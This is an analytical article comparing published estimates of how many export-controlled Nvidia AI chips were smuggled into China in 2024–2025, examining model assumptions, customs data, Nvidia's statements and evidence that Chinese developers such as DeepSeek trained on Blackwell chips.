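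Grunewald and Fist gave a 75% chance that pathway one was the only major one in 2024, so the computer counts only the small vendors in three out of four rounds. They gave a 20% chance that smugglers used both pathways, and in those rounds the computer also counts the cloud fronts. Adding them is the main reason the overall median is higher than the 118,000 from the hand calculation. They reserved the last 5% for the possibility that the whole framework was wrong, and represented it with random noise across many possible outcomes.

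They chose these weights because press reports at the time were overwhelmingly about pathway one. The main allegations made public since, against the Supermicro executives and Megaspeed, look more like pathway two. Much of that alleged diversion took place in 2025, so the weights may still be right for 2024, but they would be hard to defend for 2025.

Grunewald and Fist are inconsistent about how confident they are. They write in one place that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and in another that a figure above 100,000 is more likely than not. Their model supports only the weaker claim, because its range starts at 10,000.

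### Working back from known cases

Epoch AI's April 2026 estimate covers 2024 and 2025. Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain, and then someone in China has to sell it or hand it over to the user. Epoch AI calls these two steps diversion and resale and estimates each separately. If both estimates were perfect, they would match.

The diversion side starts from a list of 12 cases in indictments and press investigations, which together involve about 157,000 chips or 282,000 H100e. Epoch AI leaves out attempts that are known to have failed. It then adjusts the total in three ways:

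smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that reached China × accuracy of the reports ÷ share of smuggling that anyone detects

The Supermicro servers (about 141,000 H100e) and the missing Megaspeed chips (about 111,000 H100e) account for almost 90% of the total. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, since the indictment alleges that most of them did. The evidence for Megaspeed is weaker, so Epoch AI allows for anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 missing chips having reached China.

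A hand calculation shows how the parts combine. Three-quarters of the Supermicro servers is about 106,000 H100e, and half of the missing Megaspeed chips is about 55,000. The ten smaller cases add about 30,000, for a total of 191,000. Epoch AI's central value for the accuracy of the reports is 80%, which reduces the total to about 153,000. Its central value for detection is 25%, meaning that smugglers moved three undetected chips for every chip in a known case. Dividing by 0.25 gives about 610,000 H100e.

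The published median for the diversion side is about 530,000. The hand calculation leaves out the separate discount that Epoch AI applies to each smaller case, and this may explain part of the gap.

The estimate depends most on the assumed detection rate. The same 153,000 H100e would mean a total of 1.5 million at a detection rate of 10%, but only about 190,000 at 80%. Epoch AI based its central value partly on the detection rates it cites for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It argues that chip smuggling is easier to detect than drug smuggling because a smuggler who gets caught once leaves records of earlier deals. This is reasonable, but no one has measured a detection rate for chip smuggling, and a tax authority has far more information about taxpayers than BIS has about server buyers in Malaysia.

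Epoch AI's article also gives two different ranges for the detection rate. The main text has a 90% interval of 10% to 80%, while a footnote has 10% to 60% with a median of 24.5%. The footnote is probably closer to what the model used, because 24.5% is the geometric mean of 10% and 60%, while that of 10% and 80% is about 28%. The difference mainly affects the low end of the estimate, which in the hand calculation is about 255,000 H100e with a detection rate of 60% and 190,000 with 80%.

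The Megaspeed input, one of the large ones, has become less certain since April. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia later said it had visited more Megaspeed warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but did not say how many it found there. If Nvidia is right, the Megaspeed input should be close to zero, and the hand calculation falls from about 610,000 to 430,000 H100e.

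### Working forward from the resale market

Epoch AI estimated resale using Grunewald and Fist's pathway one, which multiplies the number of vendors by the sales per vendor. For 2024 it kept their range of 38 to 150 vendors. For 2025 it widened the range to between 20 and 200, because fewer journalists had counted vendors that year and the market could have grown or shrunk. Sales per vendor range from 204 to 12,000 chips a year, or 17 to 1,000 a month.

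Epoch AI made an exception for April to July 2025, when the US had banned the H20 and Chinese demand for smuggled chips rose. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion worth of chips entered China in those months and that one dealer, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million of them. Epoch AI therefore allows for a few vendors selling at a rate of up to 40,000 chips a year during that period.

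Some buyers arrange their own smuggling without a dealer. Epoch AI estimates that 82% of smuggled chips (with an interval of 57% to 96%) pass through intermediaries whom reporters could in principle find, and it scales up its total to include the rest.

Epoch AI also changed how the simulation treats the vendors. According to Epoch AI, the earlier model drew one average sales figure per round and applied it to all 75 vendors. A high draw made every vendor large at once, so the range of totals was unrealistically wide. Drawing a separate figure for each vendor would make the range too narrow, because the highs and lows would mostly cancel out. Epoch AI's version takes a middle approach in which each vendor has its own sales figure, but all the figures share a common factor for how good the year was.

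This change also raises the median, although it adds no new evidence about vendors. A typical vendor in the model sells about 1,570 chips a year, but the average is about 2,700 because a few vendors sell far more than the rest. When vendors vary independently, the total for 2024 moves away from about 118,000 (75.5 × 1,570) and towards about 200,000 (75.5 × 2,700).

With typical vendors, and scaled up for sales outside the market, the same arithmetic gives about 144,000 chips in 2024 and 121,000 in 2025. Together, these are equivalent to around 340,000 H100e at the mix of chip models implied by Epoch AI's totals. With average vendors, the total is around 590,000 H100e. The published median of the resale estimate is about 700,000 H100e, and higher sales during the H20 ban probably account for much of the remaining difference.

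### Blending the two sides

The 90% interval is 230,000 to 2.3 million H100e for the resale side and 180,000 to 1.6 million for the diversion side. Epoch AI combined the two into an estimate with a median of 660,000 and an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It gave the diversion side more weight because that side is based on cases with specific quantities.

Epoch AI's combined estimate of 660,000 is higher than a weighted average of the two medians, which are 530,000 for the diversion side and 700,000 for the resale side. That average would be below their midpoint of 615,000 because the diversion side has more weight. The combined estimate differs because, in each round, the computer drew one number from each side and took the weighted average of the pair.

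Averaging the two sides can raise the median even when both sides have the same median. Suppose each side is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 4, so both have a median of 2. The nine equally likely pairs have averages of 1, 1.5, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 2.5, 3, 3 and 4, and the median of these is 2.5. The median rises because 4 is further from 2 than 1 is, so a high draw raises a pair's average by more than a low draw reduces it.

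Averaging also narrows the interval, because an extreme result requires extreme draws from both sides in the same round. The narrower interval is justified if the two sides' errors are independent. They are only partly independent, because both sides rely on press investigations and five of the smaller cases appear on both lists.

Epoch AI could have picked one side or the other at random in each round, as Grunewald and Fist did with their pathways. The median would then have been between 530,000 and 700,000, and probably below 615,000 with more weight on diversion. The choice of method therefore adds perhaps 50,000 to 100,000 H100e to the headline number. That is small compared with the interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million, but it is a good reason not to read much into the difference between, say, 600,000 and 660,000.

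Epoch AI also calls it almost certain that the true total is above 300,000. Under its model, there is a slightly more than 5% chance that the total is not that high, so "very likely" would have been more accurate.

On 30 April, the day after the estimate was published, Epoch AI added the smuggled chips to its data on who owns the world's AI chips (*Changelog*, 2026). Figures for China's total compute taken from that data therefore also depend on the estimate's assumptions about vendors and detection.

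### Why the three estimates differ

The remaining estimate comes from Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. His *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the smuggled total for 2024 and 2025 at 452,000 H100e. Epoch AI dates this estimate to April 2025, but the article cites the Supermicro case of March 2026, so the year must be wrong.

For 2024, Zakaria used Grunewald and Fist's estimate of 140,000 chips and counted each as one H100. For 2025, he ran his own simulation with 200,000 rounds and got a median of 312,000 H100e. The same simulation had given 240,000 before the Supermicro charges became public. Zakaria raised the lower limit on smuggling in response to the charges, which increased the median by 30%. He presents this as a sign of how much a single new case can change the estimate.

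The table shows medians, with 90% intervals in brackets. It uses Epoch AI's comparison of the three estimates, for which Epoch AI converted the 2024 estimate into H100e and added up the chip counts in the ChinaTalk column. The H100e figures in that column for 2024 and for both years are ChinaTalk's own.

| | Grunewald and Fist | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | Takes over the figure on the left | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
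| Chips, 2025 | No estimate | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| Chips, both years | No estimate | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 140,000 (17,500–780,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| H100e, 2025 | No estimate | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
| H100e, both years | No estimate | 452,000 (193,500–1,345,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

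In most of the table, the medians for single years add up to somewhat less than the median for both years combined. As in the blending example, this happens because the median of the sum of two skewed quantities is higher than the sum of their medians. ChinaTalk's H100e figures are the exception, because its total of 452,000 is the sum of 140,000 and 312,000.

The estimates differ partly because they assume different mixes of chips. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes that about 83% of smuggled chips were H100s or H200s. Grunewald and Fist's model implies about 67%, and most of the rest were A100s, which are older and much slower. Zakaria ignored the A100s. ChinaTalk's total would be about 415,000 H100e if it used Epoch AI's conversion of the same 2024 estimate, which gives 103,000 instead of 140,000.

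For 2025, Epoch AI assumes that about half of the smuggled chips were Blackwells, each worth about 2.5 H100s. Its totals average about 1.7 H100e per chip. ChinaTalk's average about 1.4, which corresponds to a Blackwell share of roughly 30%. Epoch AI has decent evidence for its higher share. The Financial Times described the B200 as the most sought-after and most widely available model during the H20 ban, the Supermicro indictment includes B200s, and most of the chips missing at Megaspeed were Blackwells.

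Epoch AI says the estimates are especially close on the number of chips and differ more in H100e. This is true of the totals, but for 2025 the number of chips still explains more of the gap in H100e than the mix of chips does. Epoch AI estimates 30% more chips than ChinaTalk, and its chips average about 19% more H100e each.

The intervals are also less comparable than they look. ChinaTalk's interval for both years combined is 193,500 to 1,345,000, which matches the sum of the two low ends (17,500 and 176,000) and the sum of the two high ends (780,000 and 565,000). Adding the ends gives a correct 90% interval only if a high figure in one year always goes with a high figure in the other. Otherwise, the true interval would be narrower. ChinaTalk's interval for 2025 alone is more likely to be too narrow. Its high end is about three times its low end, while Epoch AI's is about seven times, even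 though Epoch AI drew on more evidence.

Sources give different versions of Grunewald and Fist's range. The lower limit is 10,000 in their own paper, 17,500 in ChinaTalk, and both 17,000 and 20,000 in different parts of Epoch AI's article. The upper limit appears as "several hundred thousand", 772,000, 780,000 and 800,000. Most of these are probably the same result. A simulation gives slightly different numbers each time it runs, and 17,000, 136,000 and 772,000 round to the 20,000, 140,000 and 800,000 in Epoch AI's text. The 10,000 looks like a looser rounding for a general audience. These differences matter little because the upper limit is more than 40 times the lower one.

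The estimates from Grunewald and Fist, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI share inputs. ChinaTalk takes its 2024 figure from Grunewald and Fist, and the resale part of Epoch AI's estimate uses their ranges for vendors and sales, so an error in the assumed sales of a typical vendor would affect all three. Customs statistics are a more independent source. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports.

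## How far can the estimates be trusted?

The gap in the Malaysian customs records is a useful check because it does not depend on reporters' counts of dealers or on prosecutors' allegations. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, an index of the group's work, dates the customs comparison to 17 September 2026, almost five months after the main estimate. Isabel Juniewicz wrote both, so the check isn't fully independent.

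### The Malaysian customs gap

Two customs offices normally record each shipment, one as an export and the other as an import. Statisticians call these paired figures mirror data. If a trader lies to one office and tells the other the truth, the two totals will differ.

Chip smugglers in Malaysia have a good reason to lie to customs when they export. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that Malaysia, under American pressure, introduced permits in 2025 for shipping AI chips of US origin. Smugglers have less reason to lie when the chips arrive in China, because China does not ban the trade. In June 2026, Malaysian customs officers found 72 servers, declared as computer parts, awaiting re-export in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's main airport. The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026)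 reports that they contained about $13 million worth of AI chips. If the shipment had left, Malaysia would have recorded it under the wrong heading, or perhaps not at all.

Legal trade can also produce a gap. Import statistics usually record where goods were made, while export statistics record where they are going next. If a Malaysian factory sells servers to a distributor in Singapore, which sells them on to China, Malaysia records an export to Singapore and China records an import from Malaysia, even if the servers contain no restricted chips. Countries also treat free trade zones differently and may file the same half-built machine under different product codes. Freight and insurance, which import values usually include, are far too small to explain this gap.

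Trade through Hong Kong has had a similar effect on US figures. According to CFR, a US foreign policy think tank, it traditionally pushed recorded US imports from China above the exports that China reported. The two countries' totals for 2018 to 2024 still differed by only 1.3%, but CFR warns that this average hides a large change during the period. By contrast, Malaysia recorded less than a sixth of the trade that China did. Figures for a single product are noisier than totals, but smuggling is a likely explanation for much of a gap this large. Juniewicz says only that the pattern is "consistent with" about $3 billion of smuggled chips.

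The gap of $3.2 billion would buy about 107,000 chips at $30,000 each, including the server, which is less than a quarter of the 466,000 in Epoch AI's median estimate for the same two years. The rest would have to come through other countries or under other labels. That is possible, though a server built in the United States and smuggled through Malaysia should still appear in Chinese records as American if the papers give its true origin.

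The two largest known cases could also account for most of the gap. Company-1, from the Supermicro indictment, bought $2.5 billion worth of servers, and Epoch AI values the missing Megaspeed chips at about $1.7 billion. If three-quarters of the first amount and half of the second reached China, as in the earlier hand calculation, the total is about $2.7 billion. Prosecutors have said only that Company-1 is in Southeast Asia, so its servers may not have passed through Malaysia. If they did, the customs gap mostly reflects smuggling that investigators already know about, and is little evidence that a much larger quantity went undetected.

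### How much goes undetected

The amount of undetected smuggling is the largest source of uncertainty in Epoch AI's case-based estimate. The table shows what the known cases imply at three detection rates. The first row counts every allegation in full. The second applies the discounts from the earlier hand calculation, and the third also removes Megaspeed, in case Nvidia is right that it found substantially all of the company's chips.

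| Known amount (H100e) | 10% detected | 25% detected | 80% detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All allegations: 282,000 | 2,820,000 | 1,130,000 | 350,000 |
| After discounts: 153,000 | 1,530,000 | 610,000 | 190,000 |
| After discounts, without Megaspeed: 109,000 | 1,090,000 | 430,000 | 140,000 |

The estimate varies eightfold across a row and by a factor of about 2.6 down a column. Most of the uncertainty would therefore remain even if a trial established exactly how many Supermicro servers reached China.

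If the detection rate is 25%, about 460,000 H100e went undetected. That is equivalent to four more operations the size of the Supermicro scheme, or about 150 the size of the average smaller case on Epoch AI's list. At 10%, the undetected total would be equivalent to 13 more Supermicro-sized schemes. At 80%, it would be less than half the size of the Supermicro scheme.

Epoch AI bases its 25% detection rate on a comparison with tax evasion and corporate fraud, which makes sense in that all three crimes leave paperwork. The comparison is weaker in that a tax authority can audit randomly chosen taxpayers to estimate how much evasion its normal work misses. Nobody has checked a random sample of AI servers sold in Southeast Asia, so the detection rate for chips can't be estimated in the same way. Investigators have also had less time to find smuggled chips. Some of the chips in the estimate reached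 China only months before Epoch AI published it, whereas a fraud can come to light many years later. Epoch AI points to the long delay between a BIS hold on Supermicro's shipments to Company-1 and the public indictment. Such delays suggest that the detection rate for recent smuggling is below 25%.

Large schemes, however, may be easier to detect. A scheme worth billions of dollars needs many staff, warehouses and suppliers, any of which can attract attention, while a dealer who moves one server at a time may never attract any. If investigators find most of the big schemes and few of the small ones, they could detect a small share of smugglers but a large share of chips, which is the share the model uses. Overall, 25% is a sensible placeholder for that share, but 15% or 50% would be about as easy to defend.

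The resale side of the estimate is too uncertain to settle whether the detection rate is near 25%. Its median of 700,000 H100e implies that the known cases, after discounts, are 22% of the total, but its 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million implies detection rates from about 67% down to 7%. That covers most of the range Epoch AI started with.

A fixed detection rate can also inflate the total when a new case becomes public. Suppose prosecutors reveal a scheme from 2025 involving 10,000 H100e. With a detection rate of 25% and the usual 80% for accuracy, the formula adds 32,000 H100e to the total. But the model had already allowed for undetected schemes, and this may be one of them. In that case, the detection rate should go up and the total should stay about the same. A new case should raise the total only if it is bigger than the modellers expected or if such cases are turning up faster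 than expected.

### Errors in each direction

Several problems could make the estimates too high. Most of the allegations on Epoch AI's list are unproved, and a missing chip isn't necessarily in China. The guilty plea in the Supermicro case in October 2026 makes the largest allegation more credible, but it does not establish how many servers crossed the border. Dealers may exaggerate their sales to reporters, including those posing as customers. They may also sell to each other, so adding up every dealer's sales could count some chips two or three times.

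Double counting between Epoch AI's diversion and resale estimates is a smaller problem. The dealer Gate of the Era sold Supermicro servers during the H20 ban in 2025, and some of those servers may be machines the indictment describes. Epoch AI averages the two estimates instead of adding them, so this overlap does not inflate the total. However, it makes the agreement between the estimates weaker evidence that they are right, since both may partly reflect the same shipments.

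The estimates could also be too low because investigations can stay secret for years and some Chinese companies arrange their own smuggling. Epoch AI's central assumption is that 18% of smuggled chips arrive this second way, partly because all the known diversion cases involved middlemen. That is weak evidence, because a company that smuggled without middlemen would be the hardest to catch. But even if the true share were 43%, the top of Epoch AI's range, the resale estimate would rise by only about 44%.

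The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, also leans towards the view that smuggling is undercounted. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* concludes that evasion is "likely more prevalent than suspected", because officials and companies underestimate the variety of tactics and how smugglers combine them. CSIS bases this judgement on smugglers' methods and doesn't provide its own count.

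### The online listings

In December 2024, Grunewald and Fist collected online listings for controlled chips, which seem to offer a more direct measure. They searched the shopping sites JD.com and Taobao, and Baidu Tieba, a forum that people also use as a marketplace, and checked by hand whether each result advertised a controlled chip. The 132 listings implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, not far from their median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in all of 2024.

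The similarity is probably a coincidence. Grunewald and Fist report that buyers in 2024 waited weeks rather than months for smuggled chips. If dealers held 100,000 chips and sold their whole stock every two months, they would sell 600,000 a year, more than four times the median. The stock would also have cost about $3 billion at $30,000 a chip. An average server listing, with 1,200 chips, would be worth $36 million, which is a lot for someone advertising on a web forum.

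More likely, many sellers advertised what they could order, and several offered the same servers. Grunewald and Fist call the data "patchy and likely unreliable". They also expect the search to miss large sales, because big buyers can get a better price by negotiating directly with suppliers. The listings are therefore of little use for estimating the total.

Grunewald and Fist also cite a Chinese start-up founder who guessed in 2024 that there were more than 100,000 H100s in the country. Nvidia launched the H100 after the controls took effect, so almost all of these would have been smuggled. The guess fits Epoch AI's later estimate, which implies about 108,000 H100e smuggled in the first three quarters of 2024. But a founder has no way to count other companies' chips and may have been repeating what people in the industry believed.

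Prices are vaguer evidence of how many chips are smuggled. In the cases that Grunewald and Fist collected, smuggled chips typically sold for about 30% above the manufacturer's suggested price, while Epoch AI says the mark-up could be 50% to 100%. A low mark-up suggests that buyers could find enough chips, but that could be true whether they bought 50,000 or 500,000.

### Agreement and criticism

The medians of the three public estimates are fairly close, but this is only weak confirmation because the estimates share inputs. Epoch AI also thanks Grunewald, Fist and ChinaTalk's Aqib Zakaria for feedback on its article. Consulting experts was sensible, but it meant that people who worked on all three estimates had a chance to influence the latest one. If they share a mistaken view of how the market works, comparing the medians will not reveal it.

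Nobody appears to have published a detailed outside critique of the models, and the most useful criticism comes from the modellers. Epoch AI writes that it cannot confidently choose between detection rates of 10% and 80% from the evidence. Grunewald and Fist describe their result as a distribution of possible outcomes and offer it for setting priorities "in the absence of better data". Other people who quote the medians rarely mention these caveats. It is safer to say that smugglers probably moved hundreds of thousands of H100e by the end of 2025, and possibly more than a million. The total could also be below 200,000, but only if investigators have found nearly all the smuggling or several large allegations are wrong.

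### What Nvidia has said

Nvidia was the most prominent sceptic for most of this period. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and on another occasion dismissed reports of it as "tall tales", according to an opinion article in CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site. Tom's Hardware quoted a similar denial from the company. By then, journalists had interviewed dealers in China and described individual orders worth more than $100 million.

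Nvidia also had suspicions about Megaspeed, and stopped selling to it in June 2025 after inspecting its data centres. Mollman reported that Huang later told senators Megaspeed had seemed reluctant to let Nvidia's inspectors open some boxes. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026) adds that he first became aware in 2025 that Megaspeed might be diverting chips. This reluctance does not prove diversion, but after June 2025 a flat statement that there was no evidence would have left out important grounds for suspicion.

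Nvidia's public position changed in December 2026. On 1 December, House members questioned Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reported that he admitted some Nvidia chips had ended up in China but said in his defence that the company did not know. A Republican senator has since demanded the Commerce Department letters that would show what the government had told Nvidia.

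Two days later, Huang publicly told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smuggling was happening. He described a "complicated and vast" supply chain with "sources of leakages", according to the transcript published in *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026). *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that he said the chips were diverted after Nvidia had sold them to computer manufacturers.

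Huang conceded little else. CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal* reports that he expressed "great confidence" that Nvidia's customers do not send chips to China. That is hard to reconcile with the Supermicro case, in which prosecutors accuse a co-founder and a manager of an Nvidia customer, unless he meant only the companies, not the people who work for them. He also said he did not believe Megaspeed had diverted chips. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who accused him of lying about smuggling, said that Megaspeed's chips were reportedly turning up at a data centre project in Shanghai. If those reports are right, the estimates should include some of Megaspeed's chips after all.

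Huang gave no figure for the scale of smuggling in his exchange with the committee's chairman, and his admission is equally compatible with 190,000 H100e and 1.5 million. Nvidia may not have a reliable figure, since Huang told the senators that knowing the end users of its chips "is a real problem for the world, for us". If the company cannot tell who ends up with its chips, its failure to find evidence of diversion in 2025 was not a good reason to think that few chips were being diverted.

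## What do smuggled chips add to China's AI capacity?

Whether several hundred thousand H100e is a lot depends on how much other computing power Chinese companies have. They also import some AI chips legally, buy others from Chinese designers such as Huawei, and rent chips that stay abroad. ChinaTalk's Aqib Zakaria estimated the computing power from all of these sources in the same article as his smuggling figure.

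| Source of compute | Median (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Nearly half of the legal imports are H20s, and Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the Chinese-made compute. The interval for the total is probably too wide, because its low and high ends again match the sums of the components' low and high ends.

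Zakaria's ChinaTalk colleague Nick Corvino separately estimated how much compute China's AI workloads need, and also arrived at about 2.8 million H100e. Corvino says that he guessed a lot and that both of them could be wrong in ways that cancel out. A reader of Zakaria's article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. That is about 1.6 million H100e if it refers to 16-bit calculations, which is close to Zakaria's 1.8 million for chips inside China, but only about 0.8 million if it refers to 8-bit calculations.

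### The share depends on the denominator

Smuggled chips make up about 16% of Zakaria's total, or 25% if rented chips are left out. Epoch AI puts the share at roughly a third of China's compute. Its figure is higher because it estimates more smuggled chips (660,000 H100e) and fewer from other sources, and leaves out remote access. Across Epoch AI's interval, the share would range from about a fifth to more than half.

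Epoch AI estimates that China's smuggled chips amount to 660,000 H100e. That is only about 3% of the world's AI compute, or roughly as much as the American developer xAI had at the end of 2025.

Remote access is the least certain part of any total that includes it. A blog post, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, puts it at 670,000 to 9 million H100e. With Zakaria's other figures, smuggled chips would be 18% of the total at the low end of that range and 4% at the high end. Zakaria doubts that Chinese developers can train large models on rented chips, because sending data abroad causes a delay. This is probably wrong, since chips in a training run mostly exchange data with each other inside the same data centre.

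The H100e unit also overstates the training performance of Chinese chips. On paper, Huawei's Ascend 910C counts as about 0.77 H100e. But Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that one Nvidia GB300, a Blackwell chip rated at about 2.5 H100e, does as much training work as eight to ten 910Cs. By that measure, a 910C equals about 0.28 H100e. If all Chinese-made chips are overstated by the same proportion, smuggled chips make up 36% of the training capacity inside China instead of 25%. On the other hand, Nvidia does not service smuggled chips, and Zakaria is unsure how well other engineers can keep large clusters of them running.

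Grunewald and Fist's CNAS paper (2025) gives much lower shares for 2024. Its median estimates are 10% of the training compute that China acquired that year (range 1% to 40%) and 6% of the compute for running finished models (range 1% to 30%). Their model implies about 103,000 smuggled H100e, so a 10% share would mean that China acquired around a million H100e from all sources in one year. Epoch AI's figures imply only slightly more than that for all legal and Chinese-made chips through 2025. The two shares therefore differ largely because the researchers disagree about the rest of China's compute.

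### What DeepSeek used

The best-known allegation about a particular developer concerns DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies. In December 2025 The Information reported, citing six people with knowledge of the matter, that DeepSeek was developing its next major model on several thousand smuggled Blackwell chips. These sources said that the servers first went to data centres in countries that could legally buy them, and that smugglers then took the servers apart and imported the pieces into China. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), the smugglers did this after server companies had inspected the sites.

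Nvidia replied that it had seen nothing to substantiate such "phantom datacenters" and had received no tips about them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries far-fetched reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports*. The company called the idea "far-fetched" but said it pursued any tip. The idea seems more plausible since the Supermicro indictment, which describes a similar effort to fool inspectors with dummy servers.

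In February 2026 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to Citizen Digital's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*. The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release* reports that the official believed the chips were in Inner Mongolia and expected DeepSeek to remove technical traces of their use. The official would not say how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. Nvidia declined to comment, and DeepSeek did not respond.

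When DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model in April 2026, it said it had optimised the model for Huawei's chips. In a leaked talk to investors in July, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said that DeepSeek had about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series chips. Cunningham concludes that these could plausibly serve DeepSeek's users and do much of the refinement that follows the main training run, but there is no evidence that DeepSeek used them for the main run.

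Until November 2026, the public evidence that DeepSeek had used Blackwells came from unnamed sources. Will DePue then published a technical test in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. A developer begins training by filling a model with random numbers, which a chip generates from a starting value called a seed. The pattern of these numbers depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has, which is 148 for a B200 or B300 and 152 for a GB200 or GB300. Traces of the pattern survive training, and DeepSeek and several other Chinese developers publish their finished models.

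DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of seeds and layouts for ones that reproduced these traces. The best match by chance should be about 8 standard deviations from the average. For six recent Chinese models, including two versions of DeepSeek V4, the Blackwell matches were between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations from the average. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

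This is strong evidence that DeepSeek had access to Blackwells, but it does not prove that DeepSeek used the same chips for the rest of the training, or show where they were or who owned them. The claim that someone smuggled them into China still depends on The Information's sources and the US official.

Renting is a serious alternative to smuggling, particularly for the larger version of V4. Its traces match the GB200 or GB300, which Nvidia sells mainly in racks of 72 chips, but Tom's Hardware reported that smugglers prefer eight-chip servers because they are easier to move secretly.

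### Other users

The same test found traces of the GB200 or GB300 in Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The US government says Moonshot both bought Blackwell systems and rented foreign cloud computing (Ferreira, 2026, *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*). The other matches were a later version of Kimi K3 and models from MiniMax and Ant Group.

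Some of the buyers are not AI developers. *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* (Tom's Hardware, October 2026) reported on restricted chips at a state company. Nvidia responded that smuggling is "a drop in the bucket". *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) reported that some of the universities that obtained Nvidia chips are on US blacklists.

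### A forecast for 2026 and what happened

After Trump approved H200 sales, Erich Grunewald forecast that China would acquire compute equal to about 320,000 B300s in 2026. He expected about 60% to come from legal H200s and 25% from Huawei chips made in China. Smuggled chips would add the equivalent of only about 20,000 B300s, with a 90% interval of 2,000 to 100,000. The table's conversion of 2.5 H100e per B300 assumes that he also compared chips by computing speed.

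| Source | Forecast (H100e) | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal H200s | 480,000 | Probably about 100,000 sold, with deliveries halted |
| Huawei chips | 200,000 | About 880,000, on Epoch AI's full-year estimate |
| Smuggled chips | 50,000 (5,000–250,000) | No public estimate |
| All sources | 800,000 (375,000–1.5 million) | Probably about 1 million or more |

The H200 forecast was far too high, unless by the end of the year China lets in most of the 600,000 chips reportedly waiting in Hong Kong. Tang and Tran cited an estimate that US rules would allow just under a million H200s, so the US limit did not hold sales back.

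The Huawei forecast was too low. Grunewald expected the shortage of fast memory to limit production. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei got around part of this shortage by using slower memory in half of the 1.5 million chips it will make in 2026, and that another 430,000 chips use foreign memory that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled in. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that the company expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to about $12 billion, which also suggests that Grunewald's forecast was too low.

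The overall forecast may therefore turn out about right, but with a very different mix of chips. Huawei's chips are worse for training than their H100e figures suggest, so China probably gained less training capacity than the total implies.

Grunewald's central figure for smuggling in 2026, 50,000 H100e, is about 90% below Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025. Epoch AI said in April that the disruption of several large operations might reduce the flow, but a fall that steep would be easier to explain if Chinese companies had received the H200s they wanted. They mostly did not, so smuggling in 2026 was probably above 50,000 H100e.

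### Do the controls still slow China down?

In June 2025 CNAS said that smuggling had probably reached a scale that "significantly undermines" the US effort. Judging by Zakaria's figures, smugglers have brought in about as much compute as China ever imported legally, which supports this view. Training a competitive model also takes few chips compared with the national totals. DePue estimates that the final training run for Kimi K3 needed 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwells for two to three months, and that the final runs for five of the Chinese models in his test needed about 6,600 to 9,250 in all, or around 20,000 H100e. Even if the final run is only a fifth of the work of developing a model, as Cunningham suggests, the total is about 100,000 H100e, which is less than a sixth of Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute.

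The opposite reading starts from the fact that the United States has much more compute. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire argued in December 2025 that export controls were causing Huawei to fall further behind Nvidia. His prediction for 2026 has been fairly accurate. Huawei made more chips than his central case assumed, but Epoch AI still estimates Huawei's output at less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million H100-equivalents.

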